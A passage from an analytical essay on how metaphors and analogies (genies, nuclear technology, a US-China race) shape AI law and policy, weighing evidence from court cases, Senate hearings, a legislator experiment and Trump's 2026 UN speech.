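| What AI is | 13 | Product, black box, brain, alien | Product: safety regulation |
| How it works | 9 | Agent, autonomous system, stochastic parrot | Agent: unexpected harm when systems interact |
| How people relate to it | 10 | Tool, animal, slave, frontier | Animal: who is liable for what it does |
| How people use it | 15 | Companion, judge, weapon, strategic asset | Weapon: proliferation and the laws of war |
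| Its side effects | 9 | Pollutant, usurper of human decisions, cause of catastrophe | Catastrophe: whether to pause development |

The list doesn't include genies, Frankenstein's monster or Pandora's box, though "supernatural entity" and "our creation" are close. Many entries, such as "generator of legal uncertainty", are plain descriptions. The plainer entries probably matter most in law, because statutes already cover things such as products.

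### Two cases from internet law

For more than a decade, the American military described the internet as "cyberspace", a domain of conflict alongside land, sea, air and space. According to Maas, this expanded the military's role in cybersecurity and supported the creation of US Cyber Command. The comparison made a new command a fairly natural step, since the armed forces already had organizations for fighting in the other domains. But hackers were also attacking military networks, which was a reason to create a command whatever people called the internet. The metaphor may better explain why so much of the work went to the military instead of a civilian agency.

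In a second example, from the mid-2000s, American courts heard complaints that search companies were censoring content, and the judges tended to compare search engines to newspaper editorials. The Constitution protects a newspaper's choice of what to print, so this comparison favored the companies. Comparing them to telephone companies, which have to carry everybody's calls, would have favored the people complaining.

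The search engine rulings are better evidence than the cyberspace case because the analogy was part of the judges' stated reasoning. But a judge might decide who should win and then choose an analogy to justify it, and the written ruling would look the same.

The choice of metaphor could also decide who pays when a chatbot gives out false information. Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996 protects online services from liability for what their users post. If judges treat a chatbot as a kind of search engine, its developer may get some of that protection. If they treat it as the author of its answers, the developer could be liable. In 2023 the Supreme Court decided two cases that could have clarified how Section 230 applies to algorithmic recommendations, but it did not settle the issue.

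Lawyers also give judges competing analogies, which newspaper readers seldom get. Artists who sued the makers of image generators called the systems "sophisticated collage tools" that store compressed copies of their work. Critics of that analogy replied that the systems are more like an art inspector who measures every picture and keeps none. The collage analogy suggests copyright infringement, while the inspector analogy suggests that training is legal. The judge can check which one better describes how the software works.

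### Genies and a gold rush in the Senate

Senators do use the more colorful metaphors. In *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, Leach (2026) analyzed six hearings on AI that a Senate subcommittee held in 2023 and 2024, with 21 witnesses and 15 hours of testimony. William Dally of the chipmaker Nvidia said that the "AI genie is already out of the bottle", because anyone can send AI software around the world at the press of a button. Senator Cory Booker said there was "no way to put this genie in the bottle". Both used the metaphor to suggest that it was too late to control AI.

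Leach argues that witnesses from the technology industry presented AI as inevitable and that senators adopted the idea. The order of the hearings doesn't support this for the genie metaphor, which Senator Booker used in the first hearing and Dally, an industry witness, used in the third. Booker could have heard it from the industry earlier, but the proverb is so common that he could have heard it anywhere.

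In the second hearing, Senator Richard Blumenthal said he didn't expect a pause in AI development because companies were in a "gold rush". Leach counts this as another sign of resignation. But Blumenthal still wanted strong regulation. He complained that the gold rush had no rules and few law enforcers, and a few weeks later he and Senator Josh Hawley proposed a licensing regime for advanced AI.

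Leach's study shows that the image of an unstoppable technology was familiar in the Senate. It doesn't show whether the image changed any senator's position, because it identifies themes and doesn't count metaphors or compare the votes of senators who used them with those of senators who didn't.

### An experiment on state legislators

Schiff and Schiff, who run an AI governance research lab at Purdue University, carried out one of the few experiments on lawmakers in late 2021. They worked with an AI think tank to email about 7,300 state legislative offices, each of which received one of six emails at random. Some emails told a story, others offered expert information with a fact sheet, and the control emails only described the think tank. Each type came in two versions, one emphasizing technological competition and the other ethics. One story was about growing competition between the United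 States and China, and the other was about Robert Williams, whom police wrongly arrested because of a facial recognition error.

The researchers recorded whether anyone in the office clicked on the links, registered for a webinar about AI or attended it. *Narratives and expert information in agenda‐setting* reports that expert information raised engagement by 28 percent and stories raised it by 34 percent, compared with the control emails. These appear to be relative increases, so if 100 out of every 1,000 control offices had responded, about 128 would have responded to expert information and about 134 to a story. Schiff and Schiff conclude only that stories work as well as expert information.

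The emails about competition got no more engagement than those about ethics from legislators in either party. Offices responded more in states with more professional legislatures and in states with less experience of AI policy. The results suggest that campaigners can engage legislators as easily with an ethical argument as with a warning about China, at least when the legislators are new to the subject.

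A click shows only interest, though Schiff and Schiff call the stories "persuasive" in a blog post about the study. A legislator who opposes every AI law might click to find out what the other side is planning, and an assistant may have opened the email. The stories were also accounts of events rather than metaphors, and nobody asked the legislators about containment, licensing, liability or a ban.

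The experiment also took place before ChatGPT, when AI was less of a party issue. *How New Issues Become Polarized*, which draws on a survey of 129 state legislators, notes that early AI policymaking looked bipartisan but that later events have cast doubt on whether that will last. Legislators who now see AI as a partisan issue may pay more attention to who sent an email than to the story in it.

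### The nuclear comparison

Comparisons with nuclear technology have led to unusually detailed proposals for AI. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works in which researchers draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. They use different parts of that history, including the secret wartime project to build the bomb, Cold War deterrence, arms treaties and the regulation of power stations, so the same metaphor supports nearly every type of policy in the AI safety debate.

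| Nuclear precedent | Idea for AI | Type of policy |
|---|---|---|
| International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites | A global body that sets safety standards and monitors compliance | International agreement |
| US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which licenses power stations | A regulator that makes developers show that risks are below set limits | Licensing |
| Special liability law for nuclear operators | Operators pay for a catastrophe, up to a limit, with insurance or government backing | Liability |
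| Controls on bomb materials | Controls on advanced computer chips | Limits on access, a form of containment |
| The Baruch Plan of 1946, for international control of atomic energy | An international monopoly on the most dangerous work | Ban on rival national projects |

Legislators learn very little from the comparison "AI is like nuclear technology" until someone specifies which nuclear institution they mean. Sam Altman and two colleagues at OpenAI did so in 2023, when they proposed an international body similar to the International Atomic Energy Agency.

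Critics object that AI is too different from nuclear technology for a body like the IAEA to work. A nuclear weapon has one purpose, while companies use AI throughout the economy. Inspectors can look for uranium and measure its radiation, but software is easy to copy and hide. Private companies lead AI development, whereas governments controlled nuclear technology from the beginning. AI also changes faster than international institutions usually can. Governments broadly agreed on the danger of nuclear weapons after the bombing of Hiroshima, but they still disagree about the danger of AI. The IAEA has also had trouble enforcing its own rules, so even an exact copy would have weaknesses.

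Hatz replies that an analogy can be useful even when the two things differ. First, researchers can adapt concepts from nuclear history. For example, "mutual assured destruction" inspired a proposal called "mutual assured AI malfunction", in which countries would deter each other from seeking superintelligence by threatening to sabotage each other's systems. Second, failed nuclear policies can serve as warnings. The Soviet Union rejected the Baruch Plan because it seemed designed to preserve American dominance, so an AI treaty that locks in one country's lead may fail for the same reason. Third, ambitious proposals for AI are easier to discuss because governments once seriously discussed giving up control of the bomb.

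Work on computer chips is the best example of learning from the differences in a comparison. Inspectors can't track AI software as they track uranium, so researchers looked for something physical to track and found that advanced AI depends on chips from a small number of suppliers. They then compared chips with uranium and found two weak points in a possible policy of tracking chips. Chips are harder to detect because they give off no radiation, and once someone copies a trained model's files, the model can spread without the chips.

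Hatz goes too far, however, in writing that these uses of the analogy "do not rely on similarities". The failure of the Baruch Plan is a warning for AI only if a rival such as China would distrust an American proposal for similar reasons. Hatz grants elsewhere that the comparison needs some common ground. The choice of studies may also have favored the analogy. The review included only works that examined a nuclear case or theory in enough depth and made recommendations, and someone who thought the analogy useless would have had little reason to write one.

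The reply also works better for researchers than for legislators. A scholar with 40 pages can explain where the IAEA model would fail for AI, but a senator who hears "an IAEA for AI" in a speech doesn't learn how the two cases differ.

Ordinary product safety law has so far influenced the European Union's AI Act of 2024 more than nuclear history has. Boine, in *How Narratives Are Shaping AI Law and Policy*, explains that the Act's drafters were thinking of scandals about biased software in hiring, policing and welfare, and wrote rules for high-risk uses like these. After ChatGPT appeared, they added rules for general-purpose models, with stricter duties for models trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations. Boine links this threshold to AI safety researchers, for whom nuclear weapons are a relevant comparison. But the researchers also argued on technical grounds that models become more capable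 and more dangerous as training uses more computing power, and a legislator could accept that argument without thinking of nuclear weapons.

### How the race story spread in Washington

The strongest claim about metaphors and AI policy is that technology companies persuaded Washington it was in a race with China. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, published in 2026, traces the story to 2017, when the Chinese government announced that it aimed to lead the world in AI by 2030. In 2018 Mark Zuckerberg, then under pressure over Facebook's handling of personal data, told the Senate that restricting technologies such as facial recognition would let Chinese competitors get ahead. Defense contractors used the same argument to ask for more military spending on AI. In January 2025, the head of Scale AI told Donald Trump in a newspaper advertisement that "America Must Win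 the AI War".

Companies cited the race with China in support of many different requests, which is the best evidence that they used it as a sales pitch. OpenAI's comments on the Trump administration's AI plan mentioned China more than 30 times and cited it in every proposal, including one to loosen copyright rules for training data. In California, the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz paid for a website that said a safety-testing bill, SB 1047, would "let China take the lead on AI". The companies may have believed some of these arguments, but they would have benefited from what they asked for even if China had no AI industry.

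It is harder to show that officials believed the pitch and acted on it. In 2017, Altman reportedly told intelligence officials that China had begun an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions of dollars in government funding to keep up. One official later concluded that the story was "just being used as a sales pitch". Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, but his main stated objection was that it focused on the largest models instead of the riskiest uses.

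The argument has also failed. In 2025 the leader of a technology trade group used the race with China to support a 10-year moratorium on state AI laws, according to an article on Lawfare. Senator Ted Cruz made a similar case against "European style regulations". The Senate then voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium from a budget bill.

Transformer discloses that its main funder, now called Coefficient Giving, also funded RAND and Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, two of the research organizations that the article credits with shaping President Biden's policy on China. The shared funding is a reason to be careful about the article's judgment of who influenced whom, though it doesn't make the quotations or dates wrong.

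Boine makes an even stronger causal claim, that stories are "often the engine" of AI governance. In 2016 and 2017, the AI program AlphaGo beat two of the world's best players of the board game Go. The investor Kai-Fu Lee later called its victories China's "Sputnik moment", after the Soviet satellite that shocked Americans into a space race. American writers then described an "AI Cold War", and a national commission recommended heavy spending on chip factories. In 2022 Congress approved $52 billion in chip subsidies.

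The sequence is clear, but each step also had other reasons behind it. China published its plan two months after AlphaGo beat the Chinese champion Ke Jie, and a national strategy probably takes longer than that to write. Canada had published its own strategy four months before China did, without a Sputnik moment. The American commission also warned that the United States depended on chips from Taiwan, which China could attack. That is a reason to build chip factories at home even without a comparison to the Cold War.

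### One race, opposite policies

The Biden and Trump administrations drew opposite conclusions about chip exports from the race metaphor, which suggests that it doesn't determine policy. In October 2022, the Biden administration restricted China's access to advanced chips. Many of its officials came to believe that the first country to build artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people at most tasks) would gain a lasting advantage. The Trump administration put "Winning the Race" on the cover of its 2025 plan, but around the same time it allowed Nvidia to resume selling some chips to China, according to Phenomenal World's *Great Power Antinomies* (2025). Foreign Affairs' *The Real AI Race* reports that David Sacks, then Trump's AI adviser, also cited the need "to win the AI race" when defending chip exports to Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates.

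The two administrations defined winning the AI race differently. If the winner is the first country to build a superior machine, selling chips to a rival makes little sense. Sacks defined winning as having the world run on American technology, so for him every exported chip helped. Biden also issued an executive order on AI. Trump revoked it on his first day back in office, and Sacks said it had "hamstrung" American companies. Domestic rules were therefore compatible with the race under Biden but not under Trump.

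The US-China rivalry over AI is real. The Washington Examiner's *The US-China AI war heats up* quotes Representative John Moolenaar arguing that China is desperate for American-designed chips because AI is already changing warfare, government and business. *How China Is Meddling in America's AI Debate* (Rosen, 2026) describes an OpenAI report that people in China had used the company's models in apparent influence operations aimed at American debates about AI. OpenAI has an interest in discrediting opponents of data centers, but its access to its own usage records also makes it well placed to detect such operations.

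The evidence for a race to a single finish line is weaker. In *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race*, Graylin accepts that the competition is real but questions whether the first to build artificial general intelligence would win permanently. Chan, a China researcher who testified to a House committee in April 2026, said that China is running several AI races, with more attention to goals such as efficiency. Transformer adds that China's main AI strategy doesn't mention artificial general intelligence or superintelligence, and that Chinese planners compare AI to electricity and the steam engine. However, a published strategy could leave out secret military aims, and the heads of some Chinese companies say they want to build general intelligence.

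In ordinary competition over chips and software, unlike in a winner-take-all race, both countries can accept the same safety standards, as rival airlines do.

### Trump at the United Nations

On September 22, 2026, UN Secretary-General António Guterres used the image of a runaway machine to ask for an international framework to manage AI's risks, warning of AI agents "going rogue". Later that day, Trump told the UN General Assembly that the United States "totally rejects" any attempt to build a "globalist scheme" to control AI. He argued against shared rules in terms of winning and growth. Xinhua's *Trump rejects calls for int'l regulation on AI* (2026) reports that he also refused to "stifle growth of something that will be bigger than the industrial revolution" and proposed renaming AI "super intelligence".

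Some news reports made the race more explicit. Sinha quotes a line from the speech, "whoever wins 'super intelligence', wins", which mentions winning but not a race. *Whoever wins AI race will dominate the world* (Innocent, 2026) probably refers to the same remark, but its title adds the word "race". Datoc (2026), in *Trump rejects 'globalist' control of artificial intelligence*, wrote that the country would "continue racing" toward undisputed leadership. A researcher who coded only the headlines and summaries could attribute a journalist's metaphor to Trump.

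The speech also complicates the claim that companies persuaded Washington to see AI as a race. Roytburg (2026), in *Trump calls AI oversight a 'globalist scheme'*, reports that Amodei and Altman were heading to the United Nations to ask for the kind of oversight Trump had just rejected. Both had earlier warned about China's progress in AI. Either the idea of a race had become established enough to last without their support, or Trump had his own reasons for opposing international control. Other companies and investors may also have continued to promote the idea.

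Trump gave reasons for rejecting international AI rules that were unrelated to a race. He objected to foreign control, and The New Indian Express' *Trump renames artificial intelligence as 'super intelligence', rejects international regulation of AI* (2026) reports that he compared warnings about AI to warnings about climate change, which he also dismisses. He had already withdrawn the United States from the Paris climate agreement without needing a race metaphor, so he might well have rejected international AI rules without one.
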